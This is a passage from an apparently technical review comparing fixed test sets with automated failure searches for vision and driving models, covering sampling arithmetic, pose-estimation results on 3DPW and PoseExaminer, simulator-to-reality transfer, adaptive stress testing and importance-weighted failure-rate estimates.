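The judge in VLTest has an easier task than a questioner's verifier because it receives the original question with its known answer. It first decides, without seeing the model's reply, whether that answer still holds after the change, and then whether the reply is wrong. In 14.8% of the apparent failures, the correct answer had changed, so the model may well have been right to answer differently. Human graders agreed with 89% to 95% of the failures that the judge confirmed, depending on the task. The questioner study found 75% agreement, but the figures aren't directly comparable because that study also covered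 correct answers and used crowd workers rather than graduate students. Still, checking a known answer should be more reliable than working out a new one, though it limits the search to questions close to those that people have already answered.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written brief and generates pictures with matching questions, such as a chair with five legs and a request to count them. It discards every item that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly, and human reviewers check, repair or reject the rest. Six leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 17.8% and 31.3% on the resulting 1,000 questions. Because the questions were filtered to exclude those Gemini could answer, these scores don't show how often the models fail on ordinary pictures. SABRE doesn't learn from the failures it keeps, so the next batch comes from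 the same brief unless a person rewrites it.

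## Why fixed test sets miss what a search finds

Once SABRE's reviewers have approved its 1,000 questions, the questions are a fixed test set. People who build searches give five reasons why such tests miss serious failures. A sample can easily miss a small failure region. The number of possible scenes grows too fast for any collection to cover. Test photographs resemble training photographs. Every model gets the same questions, whatever its weaknesses. Finally, photographs rarely show which condition caused an error. All five reasons have some merit, but several are objections to how people collect test images or to reporting only an average, and a tester can fix those problems without a search.

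### Small regions in a large sample

Suppose a failure region contains a share $p$ of the scenes a model will meet, and a tester draws $N$ test images at random from the same scenes. The probability that none of them falls in the region is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If the region holds 1 scene in 10,000 and the test has 10,000 images, the chance that the test contains no image from the region is 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. It includes the last column because a tester might dismiss a single failing image as bad luck or a bad label, but would probably notice five similar ones.

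| Share of scenes in the region | Chance that 10,000 images miss it | Images for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Images for a 95% chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 920,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million | 9.2 million |

A single failure of the kind a search finds barely changes a model's score on a fixed test set. One more wrong answer in 10,000 lowers the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. For a model with 95% accuracy, the uncertainty from the choice of images is about 0.4 points either way, roughly forty times as much.

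The formula also holds only if the images are independent, and many test sets have far fewer independent images than total images. 3DPW has more than 51,000 frames, but they come from 60 videos of seven actors. For a failure that depends on body shape, the sample size is closer to seven than to 51,000. If one person in twenty had a build that a model handles badly, the chance that none of seven randomly chosen actors had it would be $0.95^7$, or about 70%.

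Shu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test for a self-driving car. The test has a million images of normal roads, on which the car should keep driving, and one image with a baby in front of the car. A program that never stops the car scores 99.9999%.

This test set contains the dangerous case, so the fault is in the scoring. A tester could count running over a baby as a million times worse than a needless stop, which would raise the program's average loss from one in a million to about one. Reporting the worst result beside the average, which Shu and colleagues say is common in medical imaging papers, would also expose the failure. Neither remedy needs a search, but both need somebody to have thought of the baby. A single image is also little evidence of how the program would handle a baby in shadow or half hidden by a parked car.

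A search can't find the baby either unless the simulator can draw one. If the model does equally well on all the scenes around a small failure region, the search agent can't use the model's errors to move toward the region, and it is no more likely to hit it than a random sample of the same size. The searches on face networks did have errors to guide them, and 42% to 66% of the policy-gradient runs found a failure, even though at most two in 1,000 uniformly drawn pairs failed.

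### The number of possible scenes

With nine settings of 100 values each, the adversarial examiner could produce 10¹⁸ different pictures of each object. Yuille and Liu, who also co-wrote the examiner paper, had already made the general argument in a 2018 opinion paper, *Deep Nets*. They imagined a program that draws one object using 13 parameters for the camera, light, texture and so on. With 1,000 values for each parameter, it could produce 10³⁹ images, whereas a person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ in a year.

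Real scenes are harder to cover because they contain several objects that can hide parts of one another. An object with 20 parts, each either visible or hidden, can be partly hidden in about a million ways. Yuille and Liu conclude that for many tasks a representative dataset would have to be exponentially large, which is impossible. They add that the theory behind ordinary testing assumes images are sampled at random from some distribution, and that in practice the sample must be large enough to represent that distribution.

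With 10,000 random images, a tester can estimate an average error rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points, whether the simulator can draw a million scenes or 10³⁹. Opinion polls work for the same reason. The number of scenes matters for finding rare failures, but even then the chance of finding one depends on the share of scenes that fail, so random sampling easily hits a failure region that contains 1% of 10³⁹ scenes.

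Many of the 10³⁹ images are also nearly identical. If a model's failures depend on no more than two parameters at a time, the test only needs to include every pair of values. With nine parameters and ten values each, that takes at least 100 images, and covering every triple takes at least 1,000. Whether ten values are enough depends on how quickly the errors change between them. For some classifiers, they change very quickly. In the CMA-ES experiments on ShapeNet renders, moving the camera by about 2% of its range often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

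A search can't cover the space of scenes either. PoseExaminer's first phase could use up to 4.8 million images, a tiny fraction of the poses its simulator can generate. The search can succeed only because settings that cause large errors tend to be close to others that do. The huge number of scenes is therefore a reason to use search only when errors grow gradually toward the failures, so that the search can follow them.

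Yuille and Liu also accept that some tasks may not have this problem. In medical scans, an organ's surroundings hardly vary. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. They expect the problem to be worst in videos of people interacting with the world.

### Test photographs that resemble training photographs

Researchers usually make a test set by collecting one pool of photographs and setting part of it aside, so any habit of the photographers affects both parts. Yuille and Liu give several examples. In Caltech101, an early collection of object photographs, fish were the only objects with water behind them, so a program could find the fish by looking for water. In early datasets for image captions, giraffes always appeared with trees, and captioning programs failed to mention a giraffe standing in the open, even when it filled most of the picture. A test set from the same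 pool also has giraffes only with trees, so it can't reveal this failure.

The pose model PARE had an average error of 82.0 mm on the real 3DPW test images. A version also trained on 3DPW's training videos had an error of 74.5 mm, an improvement of 7.5 mm. Liu and colleagues then replaced the people in the test images with rendered bodies in the same poses, on the original backgrounds. On these images the errors were 79.6 mm and 75.8 mm, so the improvement shrank to 3.8 mm. About half of the original improvement seems to have come from learning how 3DPW's photographs look, or patterns in its labels, rather than from getting better at those poses.

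But a tester can draw a fixed test set from a different pool than the training images. Researchers learned long ago that models do worse on other people's datasets, and they learned it by testing on fixed sets. If a company's cameras will keep supplying the same kind of image, a random sample from those cameras is the right way to estimate the average error on such images. The resemblance between training and test images misleads people mainly when they treat a score from one collection as a measure of vision in general.

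### Failures inside the training distribution

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* that models also fail on familiar images, so a dataset without gaps would not remove the problem. The paper is the published version of the CMA-ES study on ShapeNet renders, and it calls the method CMA-Search.

In one study, the training set had no preferred viewpoint or lighting. It contained 40 objects in each of 11 classes and 1,000 images of every object, with camera and light settings sampled uniformly across their full ranges. All the objects had the same plain material and background, so a network couldn't recognise a class by its texture or surroundings. For 71% of the images that a ResNet18 classified correctly, the search found a nearby camera position that caused an error, and for 42% it found a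 nearby lighting change that did. These errors were all inside the training distribution, because the search had to stay within the ranges used for training.

These results are evidence that gaps in the dataset are not the only cause of the failures. They are weaker evidence that fixed tests miss failures, because this ResNet18 got a quarter of random renders wrong, and an ordinary test would have shown that at once. Madan and colleagues also plotted the errors against the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and found no clear pattern. A random sample detects such common, scattered errors well. The search also showed that a correct answer from one angle is little evidence that the model will be right from a slightly different angle.

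In a simpler experiment from the same study, Madan and colleagues trained small networks to separate two groups of points. Every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 in one group and between 20 and 40 in the other. Nearly all of these networks were more than 99% accurate on a fixed test set of new points drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The search still found points inside the ranges that the networks got wrong, even when each point had only five coordinates. The networks became robust only with extremely large training sets, and the size required grew exponentially with the number of coordinates.

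They report that the findings extend to natural images. For ImageNet, they replaced the renderer with a program that takes one photograph and estimates how it would look if the camera moved slightly. Small camera movements found by the search made a ResNet18 and CLIP misclassify photographs they had classified correctly. They give examples of this but no rate like the 71% for renders. They left out the blurred pictures that the program sometimes produced, and they can't be sure that the new views belong to ImageNet's distribution. The published paper adds Co3D, a collection of videos taken around everyday objects.

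A failing view "inside the training distribution" can also be far from any training view of that object, even if every camera parameter is within its training range. The simulator's camera has ten parameters, so a grid with just two values for each would have 1,024 points. The 1,000 training images of an object cover its possible views about as thinly as that grid, and even all 440,000 images together would provide fewer than four values per parameter. These results are therefore compatible with the idea that models fail on unfamiliar images, because 440,000 images may be too few to make the full range of views familiar.

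An experiment by Alcorn and colleagues weakens this reply. They added renders of their 30 objects in the failing poses to the ImageNet training data, but the networks still didn't do well on other objects of the same classes. If unfamiliar poses are the problem, a network apparently has to learn them separately for each object. However, 30 objects is a small number, and Alcorn and colleagues think that many more might help.

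### The same questions for every model

Shu and colleagues compare a fixed test to a standardised exam and their examiner to an interviewer. An exam covers general topics because everyone has to answer the same questions. An interviewer can start with those topics and then press each candidate on whatever they seem to find difficult. Shu and colleagues argue that a fixed test set no longer makes sense because different models have different weaknesses.

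Models differ in their weaknesses. In *FuzzingRL*, the questioner trained against one model kept causing more errors in that model after the fourth round, but its questions stopped getting harder for other models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, the clear overall leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came first outright in 11 but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception and in linking abstract concepts to a picture. Models with similar total scores could have quite different strengths.

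But *HumanSightBench* is itself a fixed test. It found these differences because it reports a score for each ability as well as the total. An interview reveals more only when none of the listed abilities covers a weakness, or when the weakness affects only a small part of one.

Models also share many failures. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. If each model had failed half the items in every run, and their failures had been unrelated, all eight would have had only about 11 failed items in common. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks into eleven causes. Perception accounted for 53%, including cases in which a model missed the one visible detail that mattered. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause.

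That 80% doesn't show that the models have the same weaknesses. A task that depends on which way somebody is facing will mostly produce mistakes about direction, whichever model is tested. Two models can also fail for the same reason on different tasks. Alcorn and colleagues had earlier found more direct evidence of shared weaknesses, since almost every pose that fooled Inception-v3 in their experiments also fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50. However, all three models had trained on ImageNet, and some of the pictures may have been unrecognisable to anyone.

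When models share failures, a search on one model can supply test images for the others, so researchers don't have to repeat the search for each new model.

Testing models on the same images also makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose model A gets 10% of images wrong, model B gets 9% wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. If both take the same 10,000-image test, the standard error of the difference is 0.17 percentage points, so the one-point gap is nearly six standard errors. If each gets its own 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.41 points and the gap is only about two and a half standard errors. Separate searches add further noise because one may simply have been luckier, so they are a poor way to rank two nearly equal models, though a good way to find out what is wrong with one.

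### Conditions that occur together

Photographs taken at night also tend to have street lamps, heavier clothes and blur from a moving camera. If a model does badly on them, a tester can't tell from the score whether darkness is the cause. Changing one thing at a time can isolate the cause. Yuille and Liu describe an experiment that edited a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. The network then identified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because it associated guitars with people and jungles with birds. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this because it has no photographs of monkeys with guitars.

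Such changes are easy to make in a simulator. In 2016 Weichao Qiu and Yuille placed a sofa in a virtual room and ran the Faster-RCNN detector on it from different sides and heights. Yuille and Liu reproduce the results, which are given as average precision, a detection score on which 1 is perfect. One viewpoint has no result.

| Viewing direction | Level camera (0°) | Camera raised 30° | Camera raised 60° |
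|---|---|---|---|
| From 90° | no result | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| From 135° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| From 180° | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| From 225° | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| From 270° | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The average of the 14 scores is 0.60, but few of them are close to it. The high camera lowered scores the most overall, but the size of the drop depended on the side. From 135 degrees, raising the camera from 30 to 60 degrees cut the score from 1.00 to 0.10. From 270 degrees, the same change only cut it from 0.71 to 0.65, and the level camera gave the worst score. Testing only that side would have led to the wrong conclusion about high cameras.

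Fifteen viewpoints chosen in advance were enough to isolate the cause here, without any search, so this ability comes from the simulator. A search is worse at isolating causes because an agent usually changes many parameters at once and ends on a scene that differs from an ordinary one in all of them. Someone then has to restore the parameters one by one to explain the failure.

Hand-designed tests can miss failures that depend on a combination of conditions the design leaves out. Liu and colleagues rendered the poses of 3DPW at nine levels of light. PARE's error was 79 mm in normal light, 103 mm in the darkest and 79 mm in the brightest, so strong light seemed to have no effect. When the team ran PoseExaminer at the same levels, its agents found a failure 80% of the time in normal light, 93% in the darkest and 87% in the brightest. Part of the seven-point rise in bright light may be chance.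 If the rise is real, strong light does matter, but only for poses that are already difficult.

### What 3DPW had not shown

PoseExaminer allows a comparison between a widely used benchmark, 3DPW, and a search on the same models. The search pointed to several conditions under which PARE does much worse than its average error of 82 mm on 3DPW.

One is body shape. Liu and colleagues ran two versions of this test. In one, the agents could change only the ten shape numbers while the pose stayed at a random starting point, and in the other they could also change the pose. In both, every agent ended on a very thin or a very heavy body. The team plotted PARE's error against an approximate body mass index, the volume of the body divided by the square of its height. They describe the drop in performance at both ends as large, but give no figure.

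The agreement between the agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent rewarded for errors will keep moving in whichever direction increases them, however slowly, until it reaches the limit of the allowed range. The agents could all have ended at thin bodies even if PARE were only a few millimetres worse on them. Their agreement does establish that average builds are easiest for PARE. 3DPW, with seven actors, was unlikely to reveal that, and a user who measures patients or athletes would want to know it.

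Small obstructions were another weakness. Each agent could choose the pose and the position and angle of a patch that covered a small part of the person. PARE was designed to cope with hidden body parts, and it did so in simple poses. But adding the patch raised the share of the 320 agents that defeated PARE from 75.3% to 94.5%. Against HMR-EFT, the share rose from 84.1% to 100%.

The next table adds the other conditions the team tested on PARE. The starting rates differ slightly because the team ran the tests separately.

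| Condition | Success rate without it | Success rate with it | Mean error in the failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, placed by the agent | 75.3% | 94.5% | not given |
| Body turned by up to 45° to either side | 74.2% | 75.5% | 144 mm |
| Body turned by up to 180° to either side | 74.2% | 90.4% | 176 mm |
| Seen from up to 45° above or below | 74.2% | 93.2% | 178 mm |
| Darkest of nine light levels | 80.1% (normal light) | 93.4% | 184 mm |
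| Crowded background | 80.4% (easiest of five backgrounds) | 96.1% | 228 mm |

Placing the camera 45 degrees above or below the person made a large difference, while turning the person 45 degrees made almost none. This matters to anyone who plans to use such a model with a ceiling camera. 3DPW's videos came from a handheld phone, so they probably contain few views from that high up.

Part of the increase in several rows comes from giving the agents three extra numbers to choose for the patch, and so more ways to cause an error. Liu and colleagues don't report results for randomly placed patches, which would separate the effect of the obstruction from the effect of searching for the worst spot. In some poses a patch may also hide a forearm completely, and then a person couldn't say where the hand is either.

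3DPW does include people partly hidden behind objects, and a tester could have scored those frames separately. But it has too few frames of partly hidden people in unusual poses. Liu and colleagues think PARE infers the position of hidden limbs partly from the poses in its training data, which would explain why even a small patch causes errors when the pose is unfamiliar.

### Larger, stratified and harder test sets

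A bigger test set is the simplest way to catch missed failures, but more images from the same source don't help with whatever that source leaves out. By the earlier calculation, 30,000 random images would probably include at least one from a region that holds 1 scene in 10,000, and a test of that size is practical for most tasks. But 30,000 more frames of 3DPW's seven actors would add no new body shapes.

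Stratified sampling tests rare conditions with fewer images than random sampling. The tester lists conditions that might matter and collects a set number of images for each. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 scenes, a random sample needs about a million images to include it 100 times, while a stratified test needs only those 100. If the model fails on most of them, the problem will be obvious as long as the tester reports a separate score for each condition instead of averaging them. This would cover cases such as a baby in the road, or very thin and very heavy people.

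Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. Ten conditions that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and 100 images of each come to about 100,000. Twenty conditions make about a million combinations and need about 100 million images. The tester has to choose which combinations to leave out. Someone testing PARE might well have left out unusual poses with a small object in front of the person, because PARE handled obstructions well in ordinary poses. A search has its clearest advantage here because nobody has to name the combination, as long as the simulator has a parameter for each part of it.

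A tester can also deliberately collect difficult images without running a search. Liu and colleagues did this with AIST++, a dataset of professional dancers filmed by nine cameras in front of a white background. They took 40,000 images at random and selected another 40,000 with extreme poses, using a simple rule based on VPoser's 32 numbers.

| Model | 3DPW | Dancers | Dancers in extreme poses |
|---|---|---|---|
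| SPIN | 94 mm | 108 mm | 134 mm |
| HMR-EFT | 85 mm | 99 mm | 122 mm |
| PARE | 82 mm | 99 mm | 117 mm |

A fixed test of real images was enough to show that all three models struggle with unusual poses. PARE beat HMR-EFT on 3DPW and on the extreme poses, but HMR-EFT was ahead by about half a millimetre on the dancers. PARE's 117 mm error is about halfway between its ordinary error and the 150 mm average in the failures that PoseExaminer found. The 117 mm and 150 mm figures aren't quite comparable, because the latter comes only from regions chosen for having errors above 90 mm. Even so, filming dancers could have revealed much of what the search found about poses. It couldn't have shown the effect of obstructions, because nothing stands in front of the dancers.

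Difficult test sets are biased against a model when their makers use its mistakes to choose the items. SABRE keeps only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so Gemini would presumably do very badly on the final set even if it were as good as the other models. A fairer method is to search for failures in several models and pool the results. The pool is also useful later, because a developer who has fixed a failure can run the saved images on every new version to check that the fix has lasted. Checking whether the new version has acquired other weaknesses takes another search.

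### Wrong answers in the answer key

Fixed tests can also report failures that aren't there, because some of their official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. These were text-only questions selected because they need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not apply to the rest of the exam. With only 99 questions, the true rate for questions of this kind could be between about 10% and 25%.

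Errors in a test set's answer key, like errors from an unreliable verifier, matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. Items that no model can solve are especially suspect. In *HumanSightBench*, every model failed the same 461 items. Some of these may be very hard and others may have a wrong answer in the key, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

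Vision datasets have the same problem wherever labels are hard to make. AIST++ gets its poses from software that combines the nine camera views, and Liu and colleagues found that some were completely wrong, mostly in extreme poses, so the labels were least reliable for the hardest cases. They removed labels that were inconsistent with one another or jumped from frame to frame, then checked 1,000 of the remaining images by hand.

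A renderer avoids this problem because the pose or class is set before the image is made. A search that relies on another model to judge the answers still has the problem, which gives a fixed test an advantage over it. A fixed test's answers stay the same, so people can check them once and correct them for everybody, as the physics researchers did when they reported the 16 errors to the exam's organisers. If a system writes new questions for each model, people have to check its answers every time.

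## Whether a simulated failure matters in the real world

A developer with a list of simulated failures still has to find out whether the model fails on real photographs of the same scenes, how often those scenes occur, and whether more training removes the failures.

### A planted weakness

Ruiz and colleagues removed certain head poses from a network's real training data, then tested whether simulated faces could reveal the resulting weakness. They used software to estimate how far the head was turned in each of about 491,000 photographs from CASIA WebFace, a public collection of faces. The scale ran from −1 (full profile on one side) to 1 (full profile on the other). They trained one network without the photographs below −0.5, another without those above 0.5, and a third on all of them.

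Each network compared a simulated frontal view with a turned view of the same face, for 25 faces and the full range of angles. At an angle of −1, the network with no training photographs from that side scored 0.18 lower in cosine similarity than the normal network, while the other weakened network scored 0.01 lower. At an angle of 1, the same two networks scored 0.10 and 0.16 lower, respectively. On frontal views, all three networks scored within about 0.01 of one another.

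The simulated faces therefore revealed which side was missing from the training data. The result was less clear for the first network, which also lost 0.10 on the side it had trained on. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the general weakness of both networks to having about 10% less training data, but the second network had lost nearly as much data as the first and did almost as well as the normal network on the side it had trained on.

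In this experiment, the team varied one parameter that they already knew was the right one, without any search. They also inferred the real weakness from the missing data instead of testing the weakened networks on real photographs of turned heads. That inference is safe for heads turned sideways, but much less safe for the long noses and tucked-in jaws that their separate search found, because nobody had deliberately introduced those weaknesses.

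### Real photographs and their rendered copies

Liu and colleagues' copies of 3DPW, which replace each person with a rendered body in the same pose, also test transfer. They chose the clothing texture that looked most like the original and restored any object that had hidden part of the person. They made similar copies of the dancers in extreme poses.

| Model | Images | Error on real images | Error on rendered copies |
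|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 3DPW | 96.9 mm | 93.9 mm |
| PARE | 3DPW | 82.0 mm | 79.6 mm |
| SPIN | Dancers in extreme poses | 133.7 mm | 124.1 mm |
| PARE | Dancers in extreme poses | 117.5 mm | 111.4 mm |

Both models did slightly better on the copies, so rendering doesn't seem to cause large errors by itself. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the dancers to the labels, which match the rendered bodies exactly but are often a little wrong for the real ones.

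That explanation also makes the averages harder to interpret. If wrong labels add 10 mm to the error on real images, and the artificial look of the copies adds 10 mm to the error on the copies, the two averages will be equal even though the model handles photographs better. The averages also don't show whether the same images were hard in both versions, which matters more for a failure search. The image-by-image correlation between the two errors would show that, but the paper doesn't report it.

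Liu and colleagues also searched among the dancers for people in nearly the same poses as the simulated failures. They show two selected groups of such images, in which the models make similar mistakes on the rendered and the real person. They don't report how many failing poses had a real match, or how many of those matches also failed, so the transfer rate is unknown.

### How a search selects the simulator's own flaws

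Ruiz and colleagues set out the assumption that a simulated test depends on. Let $L_{sim}$ be the model's loss on a simulated image and $L_{real}$ its loss on a real image taken under the same conditions. Then

$$P\big(|L_{sim} - L_{real}| < \epsilon\big) > \theta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small and $\theta$ is close to 1. They call this "a moderately strong assumption". It may be strong enough for estimating an average, but a search can end up at exactly the settings where it doesn't hold.

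Suppose there are 10,000 poses, and a model fails on 50 of them in both renders and photographs. On another 50, it fails only in the renders, with an extra error of 100 mm, perhaps because the renderer leaves out the shadow that an arm would cast on the chest. If the model's errors on renders and photographs agree for all other poses, the assumption holds for 99.5% of poses, and the average gap is 50 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.5 mm, which is smaller than any gap in the table above. But a search that found every failure in the renders would return 100 poses, and half of them would be false alarms.

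Small flaws spread over all the poses cause a similar problem. Suppose the simulated error is the real error plus a flaw, and the two vary independently, following bell curves with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$. If a pose has a simulated error $d$ above average, its expected real error is above average by only

$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_f^2}.$$

If the real error has a standard deviation of 30 mm and the flaw has one of 15 mm, a pose whose error is 100 mm above average in simulation will typically be 80 mm above average in reality. If both standard deviations are 30 mm, it will typically be only 50 mm above average. The flaw averages zero over all poses, but not over the poses a search selects. A tester could estimate both variances from pairs of images like those Liu and colleagues made.

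Researchers can look for this effect by repeating the failures in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) did this with three lane-keeping systems and three driving simulators. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures were valid, meaning that they didn't depend on the choice of simulator. When it used several together, 70% were valid.

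A failure that appears in two simulators may still not occur on a real road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. Two simulators can share a flaw, such as an oversimplified model of how a camera responds to glare, and a failure caused by that flaw will appear in both.

### The same drives in simulation and in a laboratory

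Direct measurements of transfer are easier to find for driving than for faces or bodies. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small car and a detailed simulation of it, and ran both on the same indoor courses with the same obstacles. They tested a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

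They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives and the program inserts simulated objects into its real sensor readings.

| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
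| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The only failures the simulation produced didn't happen in reality, and it missed both sets of failures that did. To find out why it missed the failures on the hard course, the team gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in simulation and in reality, so the failures came from how it perceived obstacles, which the simulated sensor had made too easy.

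The numbers are small and come from a toy-sized car on courses the researchers designed by hand. The experiment shows that a simulated result can be wrong, but not how often a search would select wrong results. The mixed-reality results suggest that vision tests could also reduce such errors by keeping a real photograph and simulating only the part that changes.

In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report both false alarms, where a model fails only in simulation, and false confidence, where it fails only in the real world. Filming actors in the poses that PoseExaminer found to cause failures would measure only false alarms. To measure false confidence, a tester would also have to film poses that the model handled well in simulation.

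Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings of real driving, produce more realistic images. But a learned simulator that reproduces its recordings well may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path, according to the same review, and a search for failures will often take the car off that path. The review recommends checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, and whether the simulated camera and laser scanner data are consistent, but it doesn't report how often failures found in these simulators recur on the road.

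A simulator can be useful for comparisons even if its results transfer poorly to the real world. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated driving benchmark, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in results must come from the planned change. *Fail2Drive* doesn't argue that its results carry over directly to real roads.

### Rewarding likely failures

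A simulated failure that can be reproduced exactly in the real world may still be so rare that nobody will ever encounter it. The searches for objects, faces and poses reward large errors, and at most use a plausibility prior to exclude impossible settings. They don't account for how common the remaining settings are.

Adaptive stress testing instead rewards a search for finding likely failures. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The search agent adds a disturbance $a$ at each time step, and a model of the environment gives the disturbance's probability $p(a)$. The reward at each step is

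$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the test is still running} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the test ends without a failure,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the agent earns most by finding the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another needs three with a probability of 0.2 each. The first sequence has a probability of 0.025 and a total reward of −3.7, and the second has a probability of 0.008 and a reward of −4.8. The agent learns to choose the first, even though it contains the least likely single step. The penalty for not causing a failure has to be much larger than these totals, or the agent would get a higher reward by never causing one.

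In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a system that detects vehicles with a laser scanner, tracks them and predicts where they will go. They took 123 real driving scenes recorded in clear weather and used a physical model of rain to remove, shift or add points in the scans. They counted it as a failure if the system lost a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted five paths for it that all ended more than 15 metres from its true position.

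In heavy rain, the search found failures in 51.2% of scenes and random sampling in 25.1%. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. Both methods had the same number of tries per scene, up to 2,000. This makes the comparison fairer than most of those on simulated images, although the search took about 90 minutes per scene and random sampling about 60. In tests that counted only wrong predictions, the search also found more probable failures than random sampling did.

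In a separate example without rain, the search could only delete points from one car. It found that removing 15 points at a single moment turned the car's estimated direction by almost 180 degrees. A conventional adversarial attack removed 112 points, spread over every time step, and made the system fail to detect the car. The conventional attack also had the highest failure rate in the rain experiment, 69.1%, but Delecki and colleagues consider such concentrated changes unlikely in the real world.

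The reward accounts for how the drops happen to scatter the laser beams at a chosen rainfall, but apparently not for how often it rains that hard, so it doesn't measure the risk of driving in rain. The total risk also depends on more than the probability of the likeliest failure. A system with 100 failing sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, fails 2% of the time, so it is less safe than a system with one failing sequence of probability 1 in 1,000. The method also tends to find the same few failures repeatedly, a problem that Corso and colleagues tried to correct.

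The idea would be easy to add to PoseExaminer. VPoser's 32 numbers each roughly follow a standard bell curve, so the log-probability of a pose $z$ is $-\lVert z \rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. A pose with all 32 numbers at 0.5 is $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as probable as a pose with all of them at 1. The standard search treats the two alike because both are within its limits of −2 and 2. Adding this term to the reward would favour failures in common poses, to the extent that VPoser's recordings reflect how people really move.

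### From failures to a failure rate

Suppose a camera takes 99% of its pictures by day and 1% at night. A model fails on 0.1% of the day pictures and 20% of the night ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%. Now suppose a search ends up drawing day and night pictures equally often. Out of 2,000 pictures, it finds one failure by day and 200 at night. The failure rate in the search is about 10%, more than thirty times the model's overall rate.

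Importance weighting corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a scene in ordinary use, $q(x)$ its probability under the search, and $c$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t.$$

A day failure gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and a night failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is (1 × 1.98 + 200 × 0.02) / 2,000 = 0.299%, which equals the true failure rate.

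The estimate is also sensitive to chance, because the single day failure counts for as much as 99 night failures. If the search had happened to find no day failures, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and with two it would have been 0.398%. A search that never tried day scenes would miss all the day failures, and weighting could not correct for that.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the estimate varies least when the search's distribution $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the chance of failure in scene $x$. In the camera example, that means taking one picture in eight at night, compared with 1% in ordinary use. A search rewarded only for failures would take far more pictures at night, so a good search for failures is not automatically a good way to estimate their frequency.

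Nobody knows $f$ in advance, and rare failures provide little data to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind learned it from earlier, weaker versions of the system under test, which fail more often. They tested agents that drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing, not vision models. The typical humanoid agent fell in only one of 110,000 attempts, although it had trained for just 300,000 attempts.

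To find a failure, they drew many starting positions from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the median effort needed to find a failure and the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Agent | Runs to find one failure, at random | With the learned predictor | Runs to estimate the rate, at random | With the learned predictor |
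|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

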